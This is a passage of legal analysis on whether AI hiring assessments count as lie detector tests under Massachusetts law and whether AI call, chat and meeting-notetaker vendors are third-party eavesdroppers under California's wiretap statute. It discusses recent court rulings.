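The July 2024 settlement covered Baker alone, and the parties' *Notice of Tentative Settlement* (2024) gives no amount. The complaint had estimated that the proposed class included thousands of people, who got nothing from the settlement. Within about two months, Baker's law firm filed two more proposed class actions against retailers in state court, both over missing notices, according to Jones Day's *Lie Detector Notice Requirement Spawns Suits in Massachusetts* (2024).

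### Saint Cyr v. JPMorgan Chase

The following year, another judge of the same court considered the question CVS had not decided. Mozart Saint Cyr, who took a HireVue interview when he applied to JPMorgan Chase, also sued under section 19B. The bank moved to dismiss, and on October 22, 2025, Judge Brian Murphy dismissed the claim that the interview was a lie detector test.

Judge Murphy accepted that a HireVue interview could be a lie detector test. But he thought Saint Cyr was wrong to stop there, because any device or written examination could be one if an employer used it that way. An employer who gave applicants an IQ test in the belief that people with certain scores are deceitful would probably violate the law, he wrote, "notwithstanding the apparent silliness of that usage". Massachusetts Lawyers Weekly's *Employment* (2025), which quotes the opinion at length, shows that he considered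 HireVue's advertising relevant only so far as it made it plausible that JPMorgan itself had used the interview to detect lies.

Saint Cyr's complaint did not make it plausible enough that JPMorgan used HireVue to detect lies. It described scores that HireVue tailored to each employer's needs, so JPMorgan could have been measuring many lawful things. Nothing in the complaint suggested that lie detection was "chief among its use cases". If it had been, choosing the product might have revealed the bank's purpose, much as buying a polygraph would.

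This reading is faithful to the definition, which depends on purpose. It also keeps the law from covering every interview platform whose salespeople once claimed it could detect lies. In the wiretap cases, by contrast, some judges ask only whether a vendor can use a call for its own purposes (the capability test).

The ruling is less persuasive on two points. An applicant usually cannot find out what an employer asked its vendor to score until the parties exchange documents, and Saint Cyr lost before that stage. Judge Murphy also wrote mostly about "truth assessment", although section 19B separately covers a diagnostic opinion about a person's honesty. An employer that orders an integrity score may want such an opinion without trying to catch anyone in a particular lie. According to the law firm Fisher Phillips, Saint Cyr alleged that the platform could evaluate integrity, which left open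 whether JPMorgan had asked it to.

Judge Murphy sent the notice claim back to state court without ruling on its merits. He held that Saint Cyr had no standing to bring it in federal court because she had not plausibly alleged a lie detector test. The claim may fail in state court too. Judge Barry-Smith of the Suffolk Superior Court dismissed four notice suits, against Nike, Bloomingdale's, Warby Parker and Walmart, on November 25, 2025, according to *Judge*, Pat Murphy's (2025) news report on *Ababio v. Nike Retail Services*. He agreed with Judge Saris that the law allows private suits over a missing notice, but in his view the omission had harmed nobody because the four companies did not use lie detectors.

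Joshua Robbins, an employment lawyer in Boston, objected that the decision contradicts the law's plain language and may embolden employers to omit the notice. If other judges follow *Ababio*, an applicant with a notice claim may first have to show that the employer gave a test that meets the definition.

Saint Cyr's case has since reached the First Circuit, the federal appeals court for most of New England. At a hearing on July 28, 2026, the judges seemed to doubt that the bank's tool was the kind of lie detector test that the law forbids (Cullen, 2026: *1st Circ. Skeptical That JPMorgan AI Tool Broke Mass. Law*). Judges' questions at a hearing do not reliably predict their decision, and no report of a decision had appeared by early December 2026. A ruling would carry great weight with federal judges in Massachusetts, but the state's highest court could still interpret section 19B differently.

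### What Amazon told its applicants

Two rulings in February 2026 concerned questionnaires rather than video interviews. On February 5, a Massachusetts judge dismissed a proposed class action against AT&T, whose job assessment had instructed applicants to answer honestly. Manganis (2026) reported in *AT&T Wins Toss Of Job-Seeker's 'Lie Detector' Claims* that the judge did not accept that this instruction made the assessment a lie detector test. The result seems right, because employers commonly ask for honest answers, and asking applicants to be honest does not test whether they are.

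On February 18, in *Korn v. Amazon*, Judge William Young of the federal district court in Massachusetts let a similar suit continue. Amazon had required Justin Korn to take a "Workstyle Assessment". The Employer Handbook's *Is Your Hiring Assessment a Lie Detector in Disguise?*, which describes the ruling without naming the company, reports that applicants rated statements about planning, persistence, reliability and emotional awareness. These are ordinary topics for a personality questionnaire.

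Amazon also told applicants that it "uses mechanisms to detect suspicious test behavior and responses", and that any it found, such as attempts to "plagiarize, fabricate, or use outside assistance", would affect their current application and possibly future ones. Judge Young held that Korn had plausibly alleged that Amazon used a lie detector test, as HR Dive reported. He was ruling on a motion to dismiss, so Amazon can still show that its mechanisms did something else.

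The difference in evidence helps reconcile the rulings in *Saint Cyr* and *Korn*. Saint Cyr had evidence of what a vendor advertised to employers in general, while Korn had a statement from the employer, the party whose purpose matters, about the test he took. The word "fabricate" probably helped him most, because making up an answer is a form of deception.

Even so, *Korn* could lead to odd results. Employers and schools have long policed cheating, such as copying an answer or getting a friend's help. If a mechanism that catches cheating turns a questionnaire into a lie detector test, an online typing test with plagiarism software could become one too. Amazon can argue that the assessment measures work style and that its security checks only protect the assessment. Korn's best reply is that the law covers any test whose results someone uses to help detect deception, and that Amazon's warning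 described this use. Evidence about what the mechanisms flagged should show which account is more accurate.

The two rulings also give employers a reason to say less about screening for honesty. Fisher Phillips advises employers to avoid vendors that promise "deception detection" or "honesty scoring", and The Employer Handbook tells them not to describe personality tools as verifying truthfulness. The advice is sensible, but it means an employer that secretly screens out suspected liars is harder to sue than one that warns applicants about it. Fisher Phillips also recommends documenting the purpose of each AI tool. If a case survives a motion to dismiss, those documents could become the main evidence for either side.

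### Chatbot interviewers and consistency checks

Suppose an employer uses a general-purpose chatbot to interview applicants by text and instructs it to rate each person's "integrity" from one to ten. Because the chatbot has many other uses, the choice of product is not evidence of purpose under *Saint Cyr*, but the instruction is. That written instruction is much better evidence than a vendor's advertisement, if the applicant can obtain it.

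The employer could still argue that integrity is broader than honesty because it can include keeping promises, following rules and admitting mistakes. A rating of those qualities is not necessarily an opinion about whether someone tells the truth. This argument would be weak if the chatbot was instructed to look for evasive or implausible answers, and stronger if it was instructed to assess how the applicant would handle a safety problem.

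An employer could also use functional equivalence as a defense, arguing that its chatbot does the job of an interviewer, not a polygraph. Section 19B does not stop human interviewers from judging whether candidates are honest. The comparison describes the work fairly, but the legislature restricted tests that use a device or a written examination, and an unaided interviewer uses neither. The restriction covers software even when it imitates an interviewer. A plaintiff with proof of the instruction should therefore have a good claim in Massachusetts. The same plaintiff would probably fail under the federal act, because the chatbot reads only words, and under section 637.3, because it never examines a voice.

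Software that flags inconsistent answers is a closer case. A questionnaire might ask whether someone enjoys working alone, ask again in different words forty questions later, and flag a mismatch. Personality tests have long included such checks, some of which psychologists call lie scales. A mismatch may come from a lie, but also from haste, boredom or a badly written question. Fisher Phillips reports that earlier Massachusetts decisions did not treat psychological inventories as lie detectors unless employers used them to detect lies.

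The answer probably depends on what the employer does with the flag. An employer that invites the applicant to retake the questionnaire is treating the mismatch as unreliable data, while one that rejects the applicant and records "possible dishonesty" is using the result for a purpose that the law names. *Korn* suggests that a warning about false answers may be enough for a claim to survive a motion to dismiss, even before anyone knows how the employer used the flag.

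### Whether an AI model can be the examiner

The definition covers a device that someone operates for one of the listed purposes, or whose results are "used or interpreted by an examiner" for such a purpose. The "examiner" requirement should be easy to meet in most hiring today, because a recruiter reads the score, much as a polygraph examiner reads a chart, and uses it to decide whom to call back.

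The problem arises when the software interprets the answers and rejects the applicant before any employee reviews them. An employer could argue that the legislature distinguished the device from the examiner who interprets its results, so one piece of software cannot be both. "Examiner" ordinarily means a person. Because section 19B carries criminal fines, the rule of lenity would also favor the employer if a judge found the word ambiguous.

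A plaintiff has two ways around this. One is to argue that the word "operated", which appears before the reference to an examiner, covers an employer who ran the software for a forbidden purpose, whoever or whatever interpreted the answers. The grammar permits this reading, but "by an examiner" could also apply to "operated". The phrase about purpose must apply to operating the device as well as to interpreting the results, because otherwise any test that used a device would be a lie detector test.

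The other way is to treat the employer as the examiner. Companies act through tools as well as staff, and an employer that sets a cutoff score and lets the software enforce it has used the results. This approach is attractive to a judge because it avoids deciding whether a model can itself be an examiner. It also avoids the perverse outcome of an employer escaping the law by removing the last person who might have noticed the machine's errors.

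## When an AI service is an eavesdropper on a call

An employer can hardly avoid responsibility for rejecting applicants by having software do it, because the software acts for the employer. Vendors sued under California's wiretapping law want judges to reason similarly. When a restaurant or bank uses a vendor's software to handle its phone calls, the vendor argues that the software is part of the business the customer called, while the customer argues that the vendor is a third party who listened in.

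### The four clauses of section 631

Section 631(a) of CIPA has four clauses, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out in Taylor's case against ConverseNow:

1. Tapping: intentionally tapping a telephone or telegraph line or instrument, or making an unauthorized connection with one.
2. Listening: willfully reading a message, or trying to learn its contents or meaning, while it is in transit and without the consent of all parties.
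3. Using: using or passing on information obtained in either of those ways.
4. Helping: aiding, employing or conspiring with someone to do any of these things.

A plaintiff needs to prove only one, but the using clause applies only if someone has already broken the tapping or listening clause.

Most suits over AI rest on the listening clause. Federal judges have held that the tapping clause, which refers to telephone and telegraph equipment, does not cover communications over the internet. The listening clause mentions no equipment, but plaintiffs often struggle to show that a vendor learned the contents "in transit". The helping clause lets a customer sue the business as well as its vendor. Bloomberg Government's *AI Notetaking Poses Wiretapping, Discovery, and Ethical Pitfalls* warns companies that they too can be liable if a vendor has the right to mine their data.

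Courts exempt the parties to a conversation from the listening clause because people who talk to each other expect to be heard. A vendor that counts as a party is therefore not liable under that clause, whatever it does with the call, but a vendor that counts as a third party needs everyone's consent. Section 632, which bans secretly recording confidential conversations, applies to participants as well as outsiders.

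### A tape recorder and a friend on the line

Two California decisions that long predate AI services define who is a party to a call. In *Rogers v. Ulrich* (1975), Ulrich used a tape recorder plugged into his telephone to record a conversation with Rogers without telling him, and later played the tape to someone else. The California Court of Appeal held that Ulrich had not eavesdropped, because "only a third party can listen secretly to a private conversation".

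In *Ribas v. Clark* (1985), a woman in a dispute over her divorce settlement asked her friend Clark to listen on an extension telephone while she talked to her former husband, Ribas. The California Supreme Court held that Ribas had a claim against Clark. It distinguished between repeating a conversation afterwards and letting an unannounced "second auditor" hear it live, "whether that auditor be a person or mechanical device". Secret listening takes away a speaker's control over who hears his words firsthand.

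A vendor of call software resembles both Ulrich's recorder and Clark. One party to the call uses the software, as Ulrich used the recorder. But the software belongs to another company, captures the customer's words as they are spoken and can analyze their meaning. The customer can therefore argue that the software is functionally equivalent to a hidden listener, and the vendor can argue that it is equivalent to a tape recorder. In an earlier case over website software, a federal judge asked whether the vendor was a recorder in its client's hand or "an eavesdropper standing outside the door".

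### How the two tests arose

Judges took the extension test from *Graham v. Noom* (2021). The weight-loss company Noom used session replay software from FullStory, which stored the recordings on its own servers and let Noom analyze them. Judge Laurel Beeler held that FullStory was an extension of Noom, like the tape recorder in *Rogers*, because the plaintiffs had not alleged that FullStory used the data itself. She contrasted FullStory with Facebook and the data broker NaviStone, which had collected information from other companies' websites for their own benefit.

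The capability test comes from *Javier v. Assurance IQ, LLC*, which Judge Charles Breyer of the federal district court for northern California decided on January 5, 2023. Florentino Javier had entered medical and family details on a website that offered life insurance quotes, and software from ActiveProspect recorded what he did there. The software was meant to help businesses prove that customers had agreed to receive calls, as the TCPA requires. Two weeks before that decision, Judge William Alsup of the same court had followed *Graham* in a case about the same software on a different website.

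Judge Breyer declined to follow them for two reasons. First, the extension test makes the listening clause depend on what a vendor does with the information, which would make the using clause redundant. Second, the court in *Ribas* treated Clark's listening as enough, without considering what he intended or what he did with what he heard.

That left ActiveProspect two ways to avoid being a third party. It could show that, like a tape recorder, it could not use its record for any other purpose, or that such services were so common that a visitor was in effect addressing them as well. Neither argument succeeded at this stage, because Javier had alleged that ActiveProspect could use the information and that he had not known about it. The defendants objected that Javier would have had no claim if the insurance site had written the same software itself. Breyer agreed, but replied that it had always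 mattered "who is holding the tape recorder".

Breyer still dismissed Javier's complaint, with leave to amend, because Javier had sued after CIPA's one-year deadline. The passage that introduced the capability test therefore did not affect the outcome. In Taylor's case, Judge Illston incorrectly wrote that the *Javier* court had found that the software "violated section 631". It had found only that Javier plausibly alleged that a third party was involved. Breyer later granted summary judgment to the defendants in another suit over ActiveProspect, *Torres v Prudential Financial Inc* (2025).

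Some judges use neither test and ask only whether the vendor is a separate company. Judge Illston found this approach less helpful, and it would make almost every outside contractor a third party.

### What is wrong with each test

The capability test is too broad if "capability" means technical ability, because nearly every company that handles calls on its own servers can copy and study them. A vendor whose contracts forbid it to use the calls is then in the same position as one that sells them, and the test gives vendors little reason to restrain themselves. If "capability" means permission under the contract, the test is narrower and much closer to the extension test. Judges have often inferred capability from a vendor's terms and privacy policy without deciding which meaning applies.

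In *Gladstone v. Amazon Web Services* (2024), a customer of the bank Capital One sued over Amazon software that recorded and analyzed his call. A federal judge in Washington state let the claim continue partly because no evidence showed that the software was incapable of other uses. But the case had not yet reached the evidence stage, so the judge came close to presuming that the software was capable of them.

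Breyer objected that the listening clause doesn't require use, but it doesn't require capability either, so his textual argument also applies to his own test. The redundancy he complained of is only partial, because the extension test excuses vendors who work for someone in the conversation. A person who taps a stranger's line would still be liable for listening, even if he never used what he heard, and the using clause would add liability if he did.

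A test based on what a vendor could do with a call is compatible with the Gemini ruling in *Thele v. Google*. The plaintiffs in that case lacked standing because, as the law blog Inside Class Actions reported, they had described only what the AI tool could do. By contrast, a vendor that answers or transcribes a call has received it, and only its later use of the call is in doubt.

A more serious problem for the extension test is that it conflicts with the result in *Ribas*. Clark listened because Ribas's former wife asked him to, and the California Supreme Court did not look for any purpose of his own. If a helper who does only what a party directs is part of that party, Clark should have won. A vendor can reply that Clark was a person, not a piece of equipment, but the court expressly included mechanical devices. *Ribas* also outranks *Rogers* because it came from the state's highest court.

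The capability test probably fits California precedent better, but a vendor's technical ability to use calls alone is a poor guide to whether anyone has overheard them. A vendor whose contract bars it from using calls, and that can prove it complies, has a good argument that it is acting only as its client's recording tool.

### Customer service calls

Misael Ambriz called Verizon's customer service several times. According to Inside Class Actions' *California Federal Court Dismisses Complaint Accusing Google of Wiretapping Customer Service Calls* (2024), he alleged that a Google product, Cloud Contact Center AI, provided the virtual agent that first spoke to him. When a Verizon employee took over, the product allegedly kept recording and analyzing the call to help that employee.

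Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first complaint in June 2024 but let Ambriz amend it. On February 10, 2025, she refused to dismiss the amended version. Goodwin's *AI Voice Products Subject to California Invasion of Privacy Claims* (2025) reports that she adopted the reasoning of *Javier*, so the suit could continue if Google was capable of using the calls for its own benefit. According to National Law Review's *Extension Vs. Capability* (2025), she inferred that capability from Google's terms on improving its AI models. ZwillGen's *Federal Judge Allows Google Customer Service AI Class Action to Proceed* (2025) concludes that a plaintiff may not need to allege actual use.

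She also applied functional equivalence to the telephone. MLex's *Google fails to dismiss amended claims in US wiretap case* (2025) reports her view that protecting only landline calls would be inconsistent with the law's purpose now that smartphones are so common. Holmes refused to reason from purpose in this way in *McBoyle*, but a smartphone fits the ordinary meaning of "telephone" much better than an airplane fits that of "vehicle".

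Other judges had reached similar results with related software. In *Turner v. Nuance Communications, Inc.* (2024), a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted that a maker of voice recognition software might use callers' voiceprints to improve its product, and dismissed only part of the case. *Tate v. VITAS Healthcare* (2025), from the federal district court for eastern California, concerned software that listened to calls and produced data on why people called and how the calls ended. The judge accepted that the vendor could use this data to improve the software. The plaintiff in *Tate* sued the healthcare company, so businesses that deploy these tools can be targets too.

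Judge Illston relied on both rulings when she adopted the capability test in Taylor's case in August 2025. ConverseNow advertised that its "self-learning system evolves even faster every day" because of the millions of calls it processed. It wrote in its privacy policy that it used customers' information to improve its products and advertisements. Its staff sometimes listened to calls to finish complicated orders, which also taught the software how to handle similar ones. Illston concluded that the service went well beyond an ordinary tape recorder.

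ConverseNow also argued that Taylor had not shown that it intended to wiretap her, and Taylor replied that she did not need to. Illston thought Taylor had confused the intent requirement with the test for whether a vendor is a third party, which depends on the vendor's capability, whatever it intends. Once a vendor is a third party, the plaintiff must still show that it meant to intercept the call. The allegation that ConverseNow had tailored its technology to Domino's telephone system was enough to meet this requirement because it ruled out an accidental interception.

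Section 632 protects only confidential conversations. The company argued that nobody has a privacy interest in "pepperoni, sausage, or mushrooms". Illston held that the address and credit card number Taylor had given with her order were enough to make the conversation plausibly confidential.

On November 17, 2025, the federal district court for southern California refused to dismiss *Valencia v. Invoca*. *Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New Ground* (Farley and Saladrigas, 2026) describes software that recorded calls to Invoca's clients and used AI to detect particular phrases and the caller's mood. The clients received dashboards, reports and searchable transcripts. Invoca argued that it was an extension of the company the customer had called. The court adopted the capability test and also found that the plaintiff had adequately alleged that Invoca actually used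 the calls for itself.

### Training on the calls

Allegations that a vendor trains its models on customers' calls have mattered a great deal in these cases. They show that the vendor can use the calls, which satisfies the capability test, and that it does use them, which should satisfy the extension test and supports a separate claim under the using clause. Taylor and Valencia could therefore have survived under either test. Illston pointed out that the plaintiffs in *Graham* had made no such allegation. The choice of test probably mattered most in *Ambriz*, where the judge relied on what Google could do.

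Plaintiffs without detailed allegations of this kind have tended to lose. In *Cody v. Ring* (2024), a federal judge ruled that the claim that a chat vendor harvested transcripts was too vague. In the case before Judge Alsup, the plaintiff alleged only that the vendor stored the data. Yockey got past a motion to dismiss only after adding such detail about Salesforce.

A vendor has better answers once the parties exchange evidence. It might show that it trained only on calls from clients that had agreed, or that the training served those clients. ConverseNow advertised that its system improved the service for all the restaurants it worked with. A human interpreter also improves with every call without eavesdropping, but she does not keep a copy of each call, and her employer cannot copy what she learned to other restaurants. The rulings in *Ambriz*, *Taylor*, *Valencia* and *Otter* all came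 on motions to dismiss, so no judge had to weigh evidence on these points.

### Otter's notetaker

Otter.ai sells an assistant that joins online meetings and transcribes them. The August 2025 complaint in *Brewer v. Otter.ai* put its users at more than 25 million. The court later combined that suit with three others as *In re Otter.AI Privacy Litigation*. According to ZwillGen's *The First Major AI Meeting Assistant Lawsuit* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that the assistant sends recordings and screenshots to Otter's servers, and that the company uses the recordings to train its models and build profiles of speakers. They also object that Otter leaves it to its customers to get the other participants' consent.

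Otter replied that it only carries out the instructions of the account holder or meeting host, and so is not an outsider to the conversation. In August 2026, Judge Eumi Lee of the federal district court in San Jose refused to dismiss the main wiretapping claims. According to Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026), the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged that Otter kept and used conversations for its own commercial purposes, including developing AI models, so they could proceed with the argument that Otter was a third party.

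Clifford Chance's *When AI Joins the Meeting* (2026) overstates the ruling when it tells clients that a court found Otter "had acted as a third-party eavesdropper", because Judge Lee was assuming the allegations were true. MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026) reports that she also let the biometric claim continue and dismissed the computer-access claims, but gave the plaintiffs permission to amend them.

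Otter could still rely on its statement, reported in NPR's *Class-action suit claims Otter AI secretly records private work conversations* (2025), that it removes identifying details from audio before training on it. The plaintiffs doubt that this works and complain that the company has not explained its method. Even if it does work, it would probably not settle whether Otter is a third party, because Otter would have received the conversation before removing those details, and improving a product with anonymous recordings is still a use. The practice might matter more when a court considers how much harm anyone suffered.

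Judge Lee was stricter than Illston about confidentiality. Clifford Chance notes that she required facts about the substance of a conversation, so calling it "private" or "sensitive" was not enough. Mealey's *Some Claims Dismissed In Class Action Case Against Otter.ai Over Privacy Concerns* (2026) reports that several plaintiffs failed to show a reasonable expectation of privacy. The requirement is reasonable but awkward for plaintiffs, who must describe in a public document the conversation they wanted to keep private. Taylor had an easier task because a credit card number is obviously sensitive.

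### When nobody else answers the phone

Taylor never spoke to a person at Domino's. ConverseNow argued that this made it a party to the conversation, since it could not overhear a call it was answering. Illston disagreed because Taylor had called Domino's and thought she was talking to Domino's, but ConverseNow had redirected the call.

ConverseNow's argument is better than that short answer suggests. Taylor knew that whoever or whatever answered could hear her, which is the reason *Rogers* gave for exempting the parties to a call. If Domino's had hired an outside call center whose staff answered in its name, few people would call those staff eavesdroppers, even though they could write down card numbers for their own use. And if the assistant was a third party, it is hard to see who took part in the conversation for Domino's.

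Taylor's claim makes more sense if a court separates what ConverseNow did for Domino's from what it did for itself. Its assistant took the order on behalf of Domino's, as an answering service would. But ConverseNow also let its own staff listen and kept calls to develop its own products, and Taylor did not know about either. The staff resemble Clark on the extension telephone. Using stored calls for product development fits *Ribas* less well, because that case distinguished live listening from later repetition. A company that studies a recording the next day is closer to Ulrich with his tape.

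A court that took this view would ask what the vendor actually did, as it would under the extension test. Under the capability test, an answering service might be liable for keeping recordings, even if only for its client, but might avoid liability by deleting every call immediately.

*Thompson v. SoundHound AI* raises the same problem in a state court, the Alameda County Superior Court. The plaintiff, who called a Chipotle restaurant, alleges that calls go to SoundHound's servers before any human greeting plays, and that SoundHound's software answers and transcribes them (Saladrigas, Farley and Lewis, *The Wave Continues to Build*, 2026). She heard a warning that the call would "be recorded". According to Bleicher and Landis, she argues that the warning did not tell her another company would receive the call and use it for its own purposes.

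That argument depends on her claim that SoundHound is a third party. If the software is simply Chipotle's way of answering the phone, the warning accurately described what was happening. She can also argue under section 632.7 of CIPA, which restricts recording calls on cell phones and cordless phones even if the conversation is not confidential. An appeal in her case would go to California's state courts, whose interpretation of CIPA is final.

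### A notetaker that other people cannot see

Unlike Otter, which sends a visible assistant into the meeting, Granola listens through its user's microphone and speakers. Chamberlain, a Florida woman who says she attended a meeting with a Granola user, sued the company in the federal district court for northern California on July 30, 2026. Barnes & Thornburg's *AI Note-Taking Tools, Silent Recording, and the Consent Problem* (2026) describes her complaint, which quotes the company's advertising: "Other people in the room won't know it's there." Granola offers a chat message and a video watermark to alert others, but both are off by default.

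Barnes & Thornburg, writing just before the *Otter* ruling, thought Granola's position was worse than Otter's because its product is invisible. That is true for consent, because people cannot agree to an assistant they don't know is there, whereas people who see one join a meeting and keep talking may have agreed to it. But invisibility does not help to show that Granola is a third party, since Ulrich won even though his tape recorder was also invisible to Rogers.

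The data Granola receives and its ability to use that data should matter more. The company states that it does not save audio, but it produces transcripts, and Chamberlain alleges that it trains on anonymized meeting data by default under some plans. A customer can turn this off, but other people in the meeting cannot. The company also acknowledges that it cannot extract data from a model after training. These allegations look much like those Judge Lee accepted against Otter, so the claim has a good chance of surviving a motion to dismiss.

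A Granola user may be liable whichever way the court decides. If Granola is a third party, the user may have violated the helping clause by letting it into the call. If Granola is only a recorder, section 631 does not apply to the user, but section 632 still forbids secretly recording a confidential conversation.

### When the chatbot is the other party

Plaintiffs have also used CIPA to sue over OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok, chatbots where the person is writing to the AI itself. *AI changes the conversation around California's wiretap law* (Dinzeo, 2026) suggests that the *Otter* ruling offers courts both clues and complications.

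A claim that OpenAI or xAI eavesdropped on its own chatbot's conversations should fail under *Rogers*, because the company operates the service the user is addressing and is therefore the other party. Training on the messages does not change that, since neither test applies unless the defendant is a third party to the conversation. Ulrich played his recording to another person and was still not an eavesdropper. In *Garcia v. Build.com*, an earlier case about a website's chat feature, a judge likewise held that a company cannot eavesdrop on its own chat, according to Crowell & Moring's *Chatbot Lawsuits Push Calif. Courts To Rethink Wiretap Law*. A user who objects to the training may have a claim for breach of contract or deception, but not for wiretapping.

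The result changes if another company receives the messages as the user sends them. An advertising or analytics firm whose code copied chats from the page would be in much the same position as NaviStone. The chatbot company could then be liable under the helping clause.

An AI service's role also changes when a business puts another company's chatbot on its own website. Crowell & Moring describe *Valenzuela v. Nationwide Mutual Insurance*, in which a federal judge in Los Angeles refused to dismiss a section 631 claim. The plaintiff had alleged that a vendor could intercept Nationwide's chats in real time and used their contents for commercial benefit. So the same model could be a party to a conversation when a user opens it directly and a third party when the user reaches it through an insurer's website. This follows from the law's protection of a speaker's choice of audience, since a customer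 who writes to an insurer has not chosen to write to the insurer's software supplier.

A voice assistant can create the opposite problem. Suppose a man is talking aloud to a chatbot when his wife speaks to him from across the room. The chatbot's maker is a party to his conversation with the chatbot, but his wife is speaking only to him. If the company receives and keeps her words, it is in roughly Clark's position, although she would have to show that it intercepted them deliberately.

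### A model that stays on the user's device

If a notetaker runs entirely on a laptop or phone and sends nothing to its maker, the maker has a strong defense under both tests. The maker does not use the conversation, so the software is an extension of the device's owner, and the maker cannot use a conversation it never receives. Breyer described the same exception in *Javier* when he wrote that a tape recorder has no independent ability to divulge what it records.

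A device has to be listening for somebody, and here the only person who learns anything from the model is a participant who already heard the conversation. A plaintiff could still argue that the model is itself the second listener, because *Ribas* refers to a "mechanical device" and because a model, unlike a tape recorder, summarizes and interprets the conversation. But treating the model as an eavesdropper would also make it unlawful to type notes into a program that summarizes them as one types.

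Software described as running "on the device" can still send data to its maker. Many programs send error reports or backups, and some makers collect small adjustments to a model from each device to improve a shared version. Through those adjustments, the maker might benefit from a conversation without receiving a recording or transcript. This would be a problem for the maker under the extension test if a judge regarded the adjustments as a use of the conversation. Under the listening clause, the plaintiff would still have to show that the maker learned, or tried to learn, the contents or meaning of what people said.

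A maker could also release an update that starts uploading conversations. If that possibility counted as capability, no software connected to the internet would qualify for the exception. Judges should therefore consider what the program could do during the conversation at issue. Even if the program qualifies, section 632 requires the person running it to get permission before recording a confidential conversation, just as with an ordinary tape recorder.

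## What counts as interception, and which exceptions defeat the claim

A vendor that counts as a third party violates the listening clause only if it read, or tried to read or learn, the contents of a communication "in transit". The federal Wiretap Act forbids interception, which it defines as using a device for "the aural or other acquisition of the contents" of a communication, as the court noted in *Burrow v. Sybaris Clubs International, Inc*, a suit over recorded calls. Courts have read a similar timing requirement into the federal act, so under either law a plaintiff must show what the vendor's software acquired and when.

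Both laws define "contents" as information about the "substance, purport, or meaning" of a communication. Words spoken on a call plainly qualify, so most disputes about contents concern websites. In June 2025 the Ninth Circuit issued two short rulings on contents, two days apart. According to Mayer Brown's *The Ninth Circuit Briefly Speaks on CIPA Section 631*, it upheld the dismissal of a claim against Papa John's and then revived a claim against Bloomingdale's in *Mikulsky v. Bloomingdale's*. The plaintiff in *Mikulsky* had adequately alleged that Bloomingdale's disclosed the contents of her communications to a session replay vendor. The law firm Loeb & Loeb called this a shift that lowers the bar for plaintiffs, but that is a broad conclusion to draw from a brief ruling on a complaint.

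### When the words reach the vendor

With a call tool that assists a human employee, the caller's words typically travel like this:

1. The caller speaks, and the telephone network carries the sound to the vendor's servers, because the business's phone line runs through them.
2. The servers pass the sound to the employee who answered and send a copy to speech recognition software.
3. The software turns the copy into text while the caller is still on the line.
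4. A language model uses the text to summarize the call, judge the caller's mood or suggest a reply.
5. The vendor stores the transcript and may later train its models on it.

The vendor receives the sound at the first step, before the employee hears it, but its software starts to analyze the meaning only at the third, when the employee may already have heard the sentence. This gap of a second or less probably does not matter on a live call, because Clark, the friend on the extension telephone in *Ribas*, also heard the words no earlier than the person they were meant for.

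When AI answers the phone itself, as in Taylor's call to Domino's, whether the vendor learns the call's contents in transit depends on who the recipient is. If the recipient is Domino's, the vendor clearly does, because its software interprets the order before Domino's gets it. If the recipient is the vendor, the words have already arrived when the software interprets them, and the vendor is a party to the call.

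A web chat can work differently. In *Gutierrez v. Converse*, Converse ran its customer chat on Salesforce software. According to Mayer Brown's *CIPA Claims Stumble at Summary Judgment* (2025), the evidence showed that the customer's device encrypted each message and sent it to an application at a web address Salesforce owned, and that Salesforce's servers stored it. The message traveled in separate packets, so nobody could interpret it until after Converse had received it. Salesforce therefore held the message without necessarily knowing what it said. A chatbot built on a language model cannot work that way, because the model has to process the customer's words to answer them.

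### Two cases that failed on the evidence

In *Torres v. Prudential Financial*, Judge Breyer again considered ActiveProspect's recording software, two years after his ruling in *Javier*. The software stored a record of what each visitor did on a life insurance quote form in an encrypted certificate, from which it could replay the visit. Some ActiveProspect employees could open the certificates to fix technical problems.

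On April 17, 2025, Breyer granted the defendants summary judgment because the plaintiffs had no evidence that ActiveProspect read anything in transit. In his view, reading requires an attempt to understand what a communication means, and the recorded events became readable only after the software stored and reassembled them. The plaintiffs objected that under this strict interpretation CIPA could never apply to the internet. Breyer replied that their interpretation would cover any hypothetical attempt to read a message in the future.

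On July 9, 2025, in *Gutierrez v. Converse Inc*, three Ninth Circuit judges upheld summary judgment for Converse. Nora Gutierrez had pointed to Salesforce's encryption of each message and to a spreadsheet that allegedly showed logins from Salesforce accounts. The judges thought this evidence showed "at best" that Salesforce could read the messages, but the listening clause requires that it read them or tried to. Because the judges found no violation by Salesforce, Converse could not have aided one. The ruling is unpublished, so it is not binding precedent.

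The capability test decides only whether a vendor is a third party. A plaintiff who passes it must still prove that the vendor read or tried to read the communication, as Breyer's own ruling in *Torres* illustrates. Fisher Phillips predicted that companies defending AI call tools would cite *Gutierrez* to argue that capability is not enough. They can, but the argument is weaker than it seems. Gutierrez's difficulty was that Salesforce's product could do its job without anyone at Salesforce knowing what she had typed. The products in *Ambriz* and *Taylor* transcribe and interpret what callers say, so their ordinary operation may supply the proof she lacked.

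### Judge Bybee and the telephone of 1967

Judge Jay Bybee agreed with the result in *Gutierrez* but argued separately that the tapping clause does not apply to the internet at all. In 1967 a telephone had a wire and one use, whereas a smartphone is a small computer that connects to the internet, which legislators at the time could not have imagined. The legislature updated CIPA for cellular and cordless phones in 1985, 1990 and 1992, and mentioned websites in a section added in 2017, but never updated the wording of section 631(a) to match. Bybee wrote that it "is not our job to do it for them."

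Bybee's argument from the amendments is strong because they show that California's legislators know how to extend the law when they want to. It applies best to the tapping clause. The listening clause names no equipment, and Bybee did not say that it excludes the internet. His opinion also does little to help companies whose AI listens to telephone calls, since he read the tapping clause as banning taps on those calls.

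Bybee suggested that plaintiffs like Gutierrez could sue under the California Consumer Privacy Act instead, and that they preferred CIPA because it offers $5,000 per violation rather than $750. He was probably right about the motive. But the private right of action he quoted covers data that someone steals or discloses because a business had poor security. Chats that a company deliberately routes through a vendor do not obviously fit that description.

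The Ninth Circuit may soon have to consider whether CIPA is limited to telephone communications. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argued that it is in a brief filed on June 4, 2026, in the appeal of *Drummer v. CoStar Group, Inc.* (2026). The case concerns the collection of internet addresses, so a ruling might not clarify much about how CIPA applies to the contents of messages.

### A fifth of a second

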